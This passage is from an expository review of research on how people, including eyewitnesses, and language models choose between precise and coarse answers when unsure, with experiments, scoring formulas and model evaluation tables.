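Ackerman and Goldsmith inferred that students had an informativeness criterion because the students gave doubtful answers instead of very broad ones. They did not measure any student's criterion, and a gradual trade-off with no fixed limit could produce the same behavior.

Suppose any number up to 200 is possible beforehand in the African example, and both people choose the answer with the highest value, meaning its chance of being right multiplied by its information in bits. A range 15 wide then provides 3.7 bits, and one 50 wide provides 2 bits. The better-informed person's best answer is "45–60", which has a value of 0.85 × 3.7, or about 3.2. The other person's best answer is "30–80", which has a value of 0.50 × 2, or 1.0. The person who knows less would therefore choose an answer with a 50% chance of being right instead of 85%, even with no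 limit on how vague it could be.

The experiments don't rule this out, because Ackerman and Goldsmith tested their model only against the older satisficing model. The expected-utility model did badly in the earlier experiments, but people in those experiments could choose only between two widths. People clearly avoid very vague answers, but it is unclear whether they reject everything beyond a certain width or just like answers less as they get wider.

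The estimates of the confidence criterion are also uncertain. The two methods gave similar averages but often different estimates for individual students, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67. In the experiment with the short passages, 45% of the answers to unfamiliar questions fell below the criterion by one method and 76% by the other. Both methods showed that students gave more answers below the criterion when they knew less, so that finding is more secure than any of the percentages.

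In all of these experiments, groups of 24 to 40 students at one university answered trivia questions about numbers. Except in the experiment with payments, a wrong answer misled only an imaginary friend or committee. People who answer questions at work might set very different confidence criteria. Even a few shekels changed the students' average criterion by 16 percentage points, and a nurse asked about a drug dose would have a much stronger reason to be sure.

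### Preferring a narrow category to a broad one

People may also answer too precisely because they don't realize how much more likely a broad answer is to be right. The category experiments that Yaniv and Foster cited, from Bar-Hillel and Neter's *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (1993), suggest this. People read short descriptions and ranked seven categories, some of which contained others, as South America contains Brazil.

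Different groups ranked the categories by probability, by willingness to bet on them, by which they would predict, or by how well each category suited the description. It is a mistake to call Brazil more probable than South America. Someone who bets on Brazil instead of South America gives up chances to win and gets nothing in return. Predicting Brazil is easier to defend, because the prediction is more informative if it is right. No formal rule applies to how well a category suits a description.

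People in all four groups ranked the narrow category above the broad one equally often. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an example in which about 75% of people thought a letter was more likely to have been written in Switzerland than in Europe.

Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people judge probability by resemblance. The description of the letter seemed more typical of Switzerland than of Europe as a whole, so Switzerland seemed more likely. Yaniv and Foster had suggested that people prefer narrow categories in order to be informative. If that were the reason here, people would have favored narrow categories more when predicting than when betting, because being informative earns nothing in a bet.

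Goldsmith and colleagues' students made a milder version of this mistake. They gave their coarse answers an average 71% chance of being right and their fine answers 45%, so they knew that wider intervals were safer. But they underestimated the difference, which was 37 percentage points rather than 26. Their mistake may have been milder because people can see the width of an interval from its two numbers, whereas the words "Switzerland" and "Europe" don't show that one place contains the other.

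## Studies of eyewitnesses and of answers to different audiences

A wrong answer did no real harm in the trivia experiments, but a witness's wrong answer can send the police after the wrong person, and a vague one may give them nothing to look for. Several researchers have therefore studied how precisely people choose to answer questions about a crime they have read about or watched on video. People showed much the same habits as with trivia. Penalties and audiences can change how precisely people answer, but forgetting seems to matter more.

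### How grain changes as memory fades

Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005), in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, describe a study by Fisher (1996) in which people recalled a filmed robbery. Their statements were as accurate 40 days later as soon after the film, but they were coarser. Goldsmith and colleagues tested whether people can keep their accuracy steady over time by giving coarser answers.

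Seventy-two students read a fictitious police interview about an argument in a pub and a later assault. They answered 22 questions about numbers in the interview, such as the victim's weight, either immediately, after a day or after a week. For each question they gave an exact value and an interval of a set width, such as 10 kg. They then chose which of the two to give to an investigator who was trying to reconstruct the facts.

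| Measure | At once | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of exact values | 58% | 30% | 21% |
| Hit rate of intervals | 76% | 58% | 50% |
| Hit rate of chosen answers | 71% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of chosen answers that were intervals | 43% | 61% | 75% |

Students chose intervals more often as they forgot more, but the hit rate of their chosen answers still fell by 26 percentage points over the week, compared with 37 for exact values. Most of the fall came on the first day, and the later drop from 49% to 45% was not statistically significant. Students could not have prevented the first day's fall, because even choosing the interval every time would have given a hit rate of only 58%.

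As with trivia, choosing well raised the hit rate only slightly. Picking the same number of intervals at random would have given hit rates of about 66%, 47% and 43%, which are 2 to 5 points lower. The benefit was that the exact values the students chose to give were right 65% of the time, while those they held back were right 15% of the time.

At every delay, the students required about the same confidence before giving an exact value, on average between 76% and 83%. But they overestimated how often their exact values were correct, by 16 percentage points when tested immediately and by 32 points after a day or a week. To stay as accurate, they would have had to require more confidence after longer delays.

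People may do better when they can also withhold answers. Evans and Fisher, in *Eyewitness Memory*, tested people's memory of a crime immediately and after a week. Rechdan, Sauer and colleagues (2017) report in *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation of Memory* that after the delay, people gave coarse answers more often and withheld more answers, which helped them stay accurate.

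Both strategies depend on people knowing which details they are unsure of. *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately*, published in 2026, found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy. People who had observed a seizure recalled about two-thirds of its features correctly immediately afterward and about 53% seven weeks later. The study did not examine grain, but witnesses like these would have trouble choosing which details to report less precisely.

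### Penalties for wrong answers

In a second experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues let 48 students answer with an exact value or an interval of any width. A correct exact value earned two shekels, and a correct interval earned less the wider it was. A wrong answer cost one shekel on half the questions and ten on the other half. Absurdly wide answers counted as wrong.

Suppose a student is 70% sure of an exact value and 90% sure of an interval that would earn one shekel. With the small penalty, the exact value earns 1.1 shekels on average and the interval 0.8. With the large penalty, the exact value loses 1.6 shekels on average and the interval 0.1. The large penalty should therefore make students give coarser answers.

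The larger penalty made students' answers only slightly coarser. They gave intervals for 47% of the questions with the large penalty and 40% with the small one, and the confidence they required for an exact value rose from 60% to 73%. Their hit rate was about 67% in both cases, so the coarser answers gave the investigator less information without being right more often.

One reason is that the higher standard affected fewer than three answers per student on average. Another is that students often didn't widen their answers enough. Someone who thinks a man drank six beers and says "between 5 and 7" is still wrong if the man drank four. Withholding a wrong answer always removes an error, but widening it does so only if the new interval includes the correct number.

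The penalty was also weaker than it looked, because the students knew they would never have to pay a net loss. Those tested after a day wrongly answered 43% of the questions that carried a ten-shekel penalty and so lost about 47 shekels each, more than the 44 they could have earned by answering all 22 questions exactly. A student who expected to lose that much had nothing to gain from being cautious.

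Letting people choose the width of their answers did not significantly slow the loss of accuracy in this experiment. Over one day, the hit rate fell by 22 points for exact values and 18 points for freely chosen answers. This 4-point difference is not far from the significant difference of 6 or 7 points in the first experiment, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Any benefit of free choice over the first day is small.

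### Witnesses who prefer fine details

In *Eyewitness recall*, Weber and Brewer (2008) extended this research from numbers to colors, where a fine answer might be "navy blue" and a coarse one "dark". Rechdan and colleagues report that witnesses gave more detail when they were more confident in their fine answers. When witnesses could withhold answers, they withheld any that fell below a minimum level of confidence. Brewer, Vagadia and colleagues (2018) report in *Interviewing Witnesses* that the coarse answers were more accurate on average and that witnesses were much less overconfident about them.

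Witnesses still give too many precise answers. McCallum, Brewer and Weber (2016), in *Memorial Monitoring and Control*, had witnesses choose between a precise and a coarse answer to each question. Brewer and colleagues report that the witnesses chose a wrong precise answer over a correct coarse one 13% to 15% of the time. The figures from the first trivia experiment with two fixed widths imply a similar share, about 16%.

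McCallum and colleagues found that witnesses could judge quite well which of their answers were right, but concluded that the witnesses used this knowledge poorly. Witnesses favored precise answers more when they answered in private than when they had to read their answers aloud to the experimenter. They also favored precise answers more when there was no financial penalty for being wrong.

Telling witnesses to be careful helps them choose how much detail to give, but they still make poor choices. Maras, Norris and Brewer (2020), in *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, showed 30 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults a short video of a bank robbery. Both groups strongly preferred to give fine details, which made their answers less accurate. The researchers then told participants to give the coarse answer unless they were certain of the fine one. Participants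 chose better after this instruction, but still not as well as they could have. People were more accurate overall when an experimenter questioned them in person than when they answered online, although in person the autistic participants were worse than the others at choosing the level of detail.

Witnesses may also leave out coarse details because they don't realize the police could use them. Brewer and colleagues point out that "a light-colored car" can tell officers what to look for in security footage. In three experiments with 219 people, witnesses seldom gave coarse details when asked to report everything they remembered. Witnesses who had to answer specific questions both coarsely and finely gave many more coarse details, which were about as accurate as similar details from the open-ended interviews.

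### Naming several possibilities

An uncertain witness can also say that a robber wore "a beret, a baseball cap or a bandanna". This is a form of coarsening, because the list is true whenever "a beret" is true, and in other cases too. A numerical interval works the same way, since "5 to 7 beers" means five, six or seven.

Unlike the values in an interval, the possibilities in a list don't have to be adjacent or belong to a convenient category. Suppose a witness remembers a red jacket and a green one but not which the robber wore. The witness can convey what they know by saying "red or green", but would lose most of it by saying "a colored jacket".

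Luna, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2011), in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy With Multiple Answers*, showed people slides of a crime and asked questions with five options each. People picked the most likely option as a single answer, then added the next two most likely to form a three-option answer. They rated their confidence in each answer and chose which one to report. If all five options are equally likely beforehand, a single answer provides 2.3 bits of information and a three-option answer provides 0.7.

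The 24 people in the first experiment chose the three-way answer 57% of the time, and the 20 in the second chose it 66% of the time. They tended to choose it when their single answer was likely to be wrong, but they underestimated how much the extra possibilities helped. In the second experiment, the three-way answers were right 45 percentage points more often than the single ones. People expected a difference of only 7 points, even though the instructions included a reminder that naming more possibilities would improve their chances.

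People were more confident in the single answers they chose to report than in the three-way answers they chose, but the single answers were right less often. A listener who relied on the witnesses' confidence would have trusted the less accurate answers more. The averages and test statistics for the first experiment imply that the chosen single answers were right about 59% of the time, with average confidence of about 82%, and that the chosen three-way answers were right about 71% of the time, with average confidence of about 52%. Picking three of the five possibilities at random would have been right 60% of the time.

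Luna and colleagues suggest that people think of knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who names three possibilities has concluded that they don't know the answer, so they give a low rating even to a list that probably contains it.

Police lineups can allow the same kind of answer. In *The grain-size lineup*, 384 people watched mock crimes. Some could then rule out as many members of each lineup as they wished, instead of picking one person. The researchers found some evidence that these witnesses adjusted how many people they left in.

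### Formal and informal listeners

*Different answers to different audiences* (Martín-Luengo, Shtyrov and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how the formality of a setting affects people's answers. People answered difficult general-knowledge questions and then learned whether the setting was formal or informal. They decided whether to give one possibility or several, and whether to report the answer at all. In the formal setting, they withheld more answers but preferred to name a single possibility, even though a mistake seems more serious there.

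This seems to conflict with the finding that witnesses favored fine details less when they had to read their answers aloud. One possible reason is that people in the formal setting were allowed not to answer. A candidate in a job interview may prefer silence to sounding unsure, while a witness who has to answer can avoid an embarrassing mistake only by being less precise.

A later experiment tested a wider range of settings but measured only whether people gave or withheld an answer. Martín-Luengo, Luna and Shtyrov (2023), in *Conversational pragmatics*, had 25 people answer 400 questions while imagining themselves in a job interview, in court, on a date or with friends. Adjusted for confidence, the share of answers people gave was 70% in the informal settings and 68% in the formal ones.

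On difficult questions, people's aims in a setting mattered as well as its formality. People gave 61% of their answers when they imagined being in court or with friends, where the researchers expected them to say whatever they could, and 56% when they imagined being in a job interview or on a date, where they wanted to make a good impression. On easy questions, the setting had no consistent effect. The imagined setting changed from one question to the next, so a real conversation might have a stronger influence.

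### Feedback about a witness's performance

Rechdan and colleagues tested whether people change how precisely they answer after learning how well a witness has done. In their first experiment, 87 people watched a video of a burglary. Before answering questions about it, some saw on the screen what appeared to be another witness's score. The researchers had invented the score, which was either 93% or 28%.

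Whether the score was high or low made no significant difference. But people who noticed either score later gave fine answers to 45% of the questions, compared with 37% for those who saw no score. Rechdan and colleagues suggest that seeing a score made people expect someone to score their answers too. The result is fragile, because it appeared only after the researchers excluded 15 people who had not noticed the score and combined the high-score and low-score groups.

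In the second experiment, 90 people took a practice test and received a made-up score of either 93% or 37%. The researchers told them that nobody would score the next set of answers. The feedback had no significant effect on their confidence, how many answers they withheld or how precisely they answered. Many people doubted the high score, which may have weakened its effect.

### How large the effects are

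The table compares the size of these effects, along with the effect of the larger reward in the earlier trivia experiment.

| What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the questions | Share of interval answers | 43% at once, 75% after a week |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | Share of interval answers | 40% for one shekel, 47% for ten |
| Reward for a correct fine answer | Share of fine answers | 19% for two shekels, 29% for five |
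| Another witness's score | Share of fine answers | 37% without a score, 45% with one |
| Own score on a practice test | Share of fine answers | 43% after a low score, 39% after a high one (not significant) |
| Formality of the setting | Share of answers given, not withheld | 70% informal, 68% formal |

A week of forgetting changed the share of interval answers by 32 percentage points, while none of the incentives or social settings in the table changed its outcome measure by more than 10 points. The difference may be partly because the stakes were small. Studies that offer a few shekels or ask people to imagine a job interview cannot show what people would do if a wrong answer could put someone in prison.

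Most of these experiments also made coarse answers unusually easy to give, because participants wrote down both a fine and a coarse answer before choosing one. Sauer and Hope, in *The effects of divided attention at study and reporting procedure on regulation*, call such procedures "relatively artificial". In ordinary conversation, people have to think of the coarse answer themselves, and the open-ended interviews suggest they seldom offer one.

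## Formal accounts of the best trade-off

Yaniv and Foster's formula for what listeners prefer also implies that a speaker who wanted only to please those listeners would give intervals that miss the true value more than half the time. Other formulas imply different widths, mainly because they treat wrong answers differently.

### The best width for Yaniv and Foster's listeners

The formula scores an interval by adding its normalized error to α times the logarithm of its width, and a lower score is better. A speaker doesn't know the truth, so they can only minimize the expected score. The figures below come from applying calculus to the formula, not from a published study.

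Let *e* be the average distance the speaker expects between their best guess and the truth. An interval of width *g* around that guess has an expected score of:

e / g + α ln(g)

As the interval widens, the first term falls at a rate of e/g² and the second rises at a rate of α/g. The best width is where these rates are equal, at g = e/α, the expected error divided by α. With α at 0.74, Yaniv and Foster's estimate, someone whose guesses of people's ages are off by six years on average should give a range about eight years wide, such as "36 to 44".

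If the speaker's errors follow a bell curve, the hit rate depends only on α.

| Weight on width (α) | Best width, as a multiple of the expected error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 0.24 | 4.2 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 49% |
| 0.74 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 31% |

A 95% interval is therefore best only for listeners who care much less about width than Yaniv and Foster's listeners did. When Yaniv and Foster asked people for intervals, the hit rates were 43% to 55%, close to the 41% in the table. This might suggest that speakers give intervals about as precise as listeners want.

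One reason to doubt this is that the calculation assumes speakers know how large their errors will be. A speaker who expects errors half as large as they really are would choose a range half as wide and have a hit rate of only 21%. People tend to underestimate their errors, so if they had followed the formula, we would expect them to have missed more often than they did.

The bell curve doesn't fit well either. If it did, someone with a 41% hit rate could reach 95% by making their intervals 3.6 times as wide, but the median person asked for 95% intervals needed to make them 17 times as wide. The post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* suggests multiplying the width of an intuitive interval by 1.5 to get a 50% interval, then multiplying that by 3 to get a 95% one. The combined factor of 4.5 would have been too small for everyone asked for 95% intervals.

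The formula also implies that people should be right equally often on hard and easy questions, because the best width grows in proportion to the expected error. But Ackerman and Goldsmith's students, who could choose any width, were right much less often on the hard questions, and they knew they were less likely to be right on them.

The formula gives no bonus for a range that contains the truth, which leads to a stranger result. Suppose a speaker knows that a couple married in either 1940 or 1950, with equal probability. With α at 0.74, the best width is about seven years. "1942 to 1948" then has the same expected score as a range of the same width centered on 1940, although the first is certain to be wrong and the second has an even chance of being right.

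Whether a speaker should be right 41% or about 94% of the time depends largely on whether listeners value a hit for its own sake. Isengildina and Mattos estimated what students would pay for a hit, a smaller error and a narrower range, and putting those three amounts into the same calculation gives the higher figure. It is not a firm estimate, since the study was small and covered a narrow range of widths. In the version of their formula that fit best, each extra dollar of width lowers what students would pay by the same amount, so the best hit rate falls as the price being forecast becomes harder to predict.

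### Dorst and Mandelkern's account of good guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, start from judgments about which guesses sound reasonable. In one example, Latif has been accepted by four law schools, and past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are sensible guesses about where he will go. "Harvard" and "Yale or Stanford" are strange guesses, and so is "Not Yale", although it is more likely to be true than "Yale".

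Probability alone can't explain this. *Guessing as compression*, which offers a rival theory, gives the example of someone who sees a small bird. "A sparrow or an ostrich" is at least as likely to be true as "a sparrow", but nobody would say it.

Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people balance a guess's probability against its informativeness, which they measure as the share of possible answers it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its informativeness is 3/4. The expected value of a guess is:

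P × J^Q

Here *P* is the chance that the guess is true, *Q* is its informativeness, and *J* is how much the guesser values being informative. If *J* is 1, only probability counts. A larger *J* favors more specific guesses.

| Guess | Chance of being true | Informativeness | Value at J = 2 | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
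| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess is the three-school answer at J = 2, "Yale or Harvard" at J = 5 and "Yale" at J = 12. "Yale or Stanford" is never best, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true.

The model allows any level of precision, from one school to all four, but Dorst and Mandelkern think people prefer to stop at a natural gap between the probabilities. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40% chance and the other two 10% each, "Yale or Harvard" would be an obvious guess, while "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would seem arbitrary.

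A false guess is worth nothing in this model, however close it comes. Once the truth is known, the false guess that the United Nations has "140–150" members is worth less than the true guess "50–300". Most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred "140–150". Dorst and Mandelkern can still explain that preference, because a false guess may have had the higher expected value when the speaker made it.

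*Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) gives an account of permissible guesses that does not use expected utility. For deciding how precise an answer should be, the dispute over expected utility matters less than how much a speaker should value being informative, which the accounts leave open.

### Whether narrow intervals are reasonable

Dorst and Mandelkern use their model to defend people who give narrow intervals. They argue that people treat a request for a 90% interval much like an everyday question such as "What do you think will happen?", which is a request for a guess. This would explain why the requested percentage hardly affects the interval's width, and why people doubt their own 90% intervals. It also fits the wider intervals people give when asked for each end separately. "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million" as a lower limit, so people gain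 nothing by choosing the higher number.

The obvious objection is that the researchers asked for 90% intervals. An interval with an even chance of being right may be ideal in conversation, but it doesn't meet that request. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people misunderstand the request, but think the habit behind the mistake is a good one. Similarly, people asked to name the ink color of a printed word often read the word instead, but that doesn't make automatic reading irrational.

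Another objection is that people should be able to give true 90% intervals when doing so earns them more money. The reply is that in most studies it doesn't. Rewarding hits encourages enormous intervals, and rewarding calibration encourages people to mix enormous intervals with a few absurd ones. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory predicts that a better payment scheme would change people's answers, and they concede that if it didn't, people would be failing at the task.

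The defense is also hard to test because *J* can take almost any value. Suppose a speaker's beliefs follow a bell curve, and the possible answers span ten standard deviations. Under the formula, the best interval has a hit rate of about 90% at *J* = 3, 79% at *J* = 10, 60% at *J* = 100 and 47% at *J* = 1,000. A hit rate of 45%, typical of the experiments, requires a *J* of about 1,700, or about 40 if the possible answers span only five standard deviations. A high *J* may be reasonable, since naming a clear favorite among dozens of candidates can require a *J* above 2,000. But the model can't show that 45% is the right hit rate, because a different choice of *J* would justify 90%.

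*J* also doesn't reflect what is at stake for the listener. Dorst and Mandelkern imagine someone who will be punched unless they guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar. That person should name a number, but the threat doesn't change what they think. The model covers a person's best guess, but not what to tell someone who will act on it.

### Scores that reward honest intervals

The interval score gives forecasters an incentive to report an honest 90% interval. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval* (2025) traces the score to a 1972 paper by Winkler. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the truth falls outside it, and lower is better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that the penalty is proportional to the distance between the truth and the nearer end of the interval.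 That distance is multiplied by 2 divided by the share of misses allowed, which gives 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% one.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving an honest interval. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit always adds one point for width, but it avoids 20 penalty points if the truth lies above the interval. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the forecaster should stop when exactly 5% of the probability lies above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, giving the 41% interval from the earlier table when asked for 90% makes the expected score about twice as bad as an honest answer would.

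Enormous intervals don't help either, because each one adds its full width to the score.

An interval that misses the truth can get a better (lower) score than one that contains it. For the United Nations question, "50–300" scores 250, its width. As a 90% interval, "140–150" scores 190, made up of 10 for its width and 20 × 9 for missing by nine. As a 95% interval, it scores 370. The preference of Yaniv and Foster's participants for "140–150" therefore agrees with the interval score only up to a requested confidence of 92.5%.

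*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports a proof that no scoring rule of this kind can reward people for giving the shortest interval with a given chance of being right, though it can reward them for giving an interval that is equally likely to miss on either side. These intervals differ when beliefs are lopsided, so researchers who use the score have to ask for the one with equal chances of missing on either side.

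Interval scores are also hard to combine across different kinds of questions. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that when an interval contains the truth, its score depends directly on its width. A question about a country's population could therefore far outweigh one about a person's age. Applying the score to logarithms reduces this problem for positive quantities, and reporting honest intervals is still the best strategy.

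With an interval score, the person asking chooses the confidence level and the speaker only has to report what they believe. In Yaniv and Foster's formula and in Dorst and Mandelkern's, the speaker also has to decide how much precision is worth, and the listener may not know the speaker's choice.

### Giving a precise estimate and saying how firm it is

Lewis advises giving a precise figure and saying how firm it is, which would avoid much of the trade-off. For example, a forecaster could put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 percentage points. For a quantity, the speaker can add a range, as in "165 cm, with a 95% range of 130 to 190".

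Lewis argues that rounding throws away information that the listener may need. If someone rounds 12% to 10% and uses the rounded figure to estimate the value of famine prevention, the estimate will be about a sixth too low, and further rounding can add to the error.

Lewis argues that even rough guesses can lose information when rounded, citing research on forecasting tournaments in which rounding forecasts to seven levels made even mediocre forecasters less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points detectably reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters. Lewis suspects that it also hurts the others, but too little for the studies to detect. Rounding to seven levels worsened a typical forecaster's score by only about 1%, so the case for precision rests mainly on decisions where small differences matter. Lewis agrees that "back in quarter of an hour-ish" is good enough for a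 trip into town.

The argument is strongest for probabilities, because rounding "12%" to "10%" doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, whereas shortening "March 10, 1879" to "1879" does. Lewis's approach can still work for dates, as in "1879, and my best guess is March 10", but the listener has to remember which part was the guess.

### Choosing how precisely to give a date of birth

Ellinger and Groh propose a formula that scores both coarse answers and abstentions. A correct answer scores the fraction of an exact day's information that it provides, an incorrect answer scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0. They penalize errors because a wrong answer can mislead the user, whereas some earlier measures gave both errors and abstentions zero.

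If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, *G* is its information value and *c* is the cost of an error, its expected value is:

p × G − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a speaker has a 30% chance of being right about the day someone was born, 75% about the year, 92% about the decade and 99% about the century. The table shows the expected value of each answer at four penalties for being wrong. Ellinger and Groh use a penalty of 1, so a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct exact date does good.

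| Answer | Chance of being right | Information value | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 5 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −3.20 | −13.70 |
| Year | 75% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.85 | −4.60 |
| Decade | 92% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.07 | −1.27 |
| Century | 99% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer depends on the penalty for an error, even if the speaker's knowledge stays the same. The speaker should name the year if the penalty is below about 0.43, the decade if it is between about 0.43 and 2.2, and the century if it is between about 2.2 and 17.8. Above that, the speaker should say "I don't know".

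Coarser answers also need to be more certain to be worth giving. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, giving an exact day is better than abstaining when the day has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is 65% for a year, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century, because a wrong century carries the same penalty as a wrong day but a correct one brings a much smaller reward. In the satisficing model, by contrast, people apply the same confidence criterion to every answer.

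The best answer also depends on how information is measured. If an answer were instead valued by the share of possible dates it rules out, naming the decade would be best if errors carried no penalty, and naming the century would be best at a penalty of 1. Even at a penalty of 20, naming the century would be much better than abstaining.

With a fixed penalty for error, a wrong day in the right year counts as much as a date two centuries off. In the example, 70 of every 100 exact dates would be wrong, but 45 of those 70 would still have the right year. If listeners could keep whatever part of the date was correct and the false part did them no harm, giving the exact day would always be best. The case for a less precise answer therefore depends on how much harm the false details do.

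That harm depends on what the listener wants the date for. A wrong day hardly matters to someone placing a scientist in the right period, but it could invalidate an official form. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their formula does not account for such differences. It also gives "I don't know" no penalty, which is reasonable if the listener can easily look up the answer, but less so if they will otherwise have to guess.

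The formula also has no separate way to score an answer that combines two levels of confidence, such as "1879, possibly March 10". Scoring it as an exact date would penalize the speaker for a wrong day despite the word "possibly", and scoring it as a year would give no credit for a correct day.

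## Tests of how specific language models are when they are unsure

Language models tend to give exact dates, names and places even when they can reliably give only a broader answer. Researchers have made these answers broader by combining several replies, training the models and editing their output. The numerical intervals that models give, like those people give, miss the true value too often.

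### Accepting correct answers at several grains

Tests of factual knowledge normally accept only one level of detail. A model that answers "1958" gets no credit if the expected answer is "December 1, 1958". Yona and colleagues built a test that also accepts broader answers. They took existing questions and used Wikidata, an online database of facts, to find descriptions of the people and places involved. They then had a language model write increasingly broad versions of each answer. This gave them 12,452 questions with about three correct answers each. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

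Two versions of PaLM 2, an older Google model, usually gave a detailed answer, whether or not it was right. Accepting broader answers as well raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because they seldom gave any.

To get broader answers, Yona and colleagues used a method with three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, on a setting that makes its replies vary.
2. Show all the replies to a language model and ask what they have in common.
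3. Give the shared part as the answer, or "I don't know" if the replies share nothing meaningful.

ChatGPT gave three different dates of birth for Mark Bils, all in 1958, so the method should return "1958". Taking more samples, or making them vary more, produces more disagreement and therefore broader answers.

About half of the smaller PaLM 2 model's ordinary answers were wrong. Either inviting the model to say "I don't know" or combining its replies reduced the share of wrong answers to between 35% and 37%. But the model declined about 20% of the questions when invited to say "I don't know", while combining replies left only 7% unanswered. About 20% of the combined answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5% without combining.

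The method helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, the larger model's exact answers became much less accurate, but its accuracy leveled off when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have less detailed knowledge of obscure subjects rather than no knowledge. They also point out that less specific answers are easier to guess. For example, a model might say "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian.

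### Measuring grain without a list of answers

Most questions don't come with a list of acceptable answers at each grain. Ellinger and colleagues developed Granuscore, which scores any text from 0 (finest) to 100 (coarsest) without such a list. It represents each word or phrase as a point in a space where general concepts lie near the center and specific ones farther out. The score depends on the point's distance from the center and its position relative to 999 reference points. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. When two answers to the same question differ in grain, Granuscore orders them correctly 89% of the time, while ordering them by word count does little better than chance.

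Ellinger and colleagues scored how specific several models' answers to 16,689 questions were, with lower scores meaning more specific answers. Wrong answers were slightly more specific than right ones, averaging 66.0 against 69.6. But the questions that models got wrong also called for much more specific answers. Their reference answers averaged 45.8, against 59.4 for the questions that models got right. The result therefore doesn't show that models were wrong because they chose to be too specific.

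### Training models to give only the details they repeat

Combining replies takes many attempts at each question. Ellinger and Groh tested whether a model can learn to give the broader answer the first time. They used 1,640 well-known people and asked each model when and where they were born and died. To train a model, they:

1. Asked it each question 20 times.
2. Found the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If the replies gave different days but agreed on 1879, that value was "1879".
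3. Rewrote the model's own replies to give only that value, or used "I don't know" if no value had enough support.
4. Trained the model to give those answers.

These steps did not use the true answers. The aim was to get the model to state what it could already produce consistently, because teaching it new facts may increase how often it makes things up.

The researchers added questions on other subjects from Yona and colleagues' set. For these questions, they took the correct answer at every level of detail and checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than each of 20 wrong answers, using three wordings of the question. They trained the model to give the most specific correct answer that passed, provided all the less specific ones passed too.

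Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on about 160 people left out of the training. The table gives the models' utility scores, multiplied by 100. A correct exact day or city scores 100, a correct but coarser answer scores less, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −100. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. "Best fixed level" means shortening all finer answers to one level, such as the year. The researchers chose that level afterward to give the model its highest possible score.

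| Model | Questions | Ordinary answers | Best fixed level | 20 replies combined | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2) | Dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3) | Dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | Dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | Dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5 (1.2) | Places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 (3) | Places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
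| Qwen3.5 (9) | Places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | Places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Six of the eight scores for ordinary answers are below zero, so on those questions the model would have scored higher by always saying "I don't know".

Shortening Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, so more than a third of its answers had the right year but a wrong or unverifiable day or month. After training, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.5%, but its score was twice as high. It must have given more precise correct answers, abstained on questions it would have got wrong, or both.

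A model can be right most of the time and still score poorly. Among fixed levels of precision for dates, LFM scored best when it always named the century, which was right 87% of the time. But a correct century earns only 18 points and a wrong one loses 100, so LFM scored 3.4, barely more than it would have scored by not answering.

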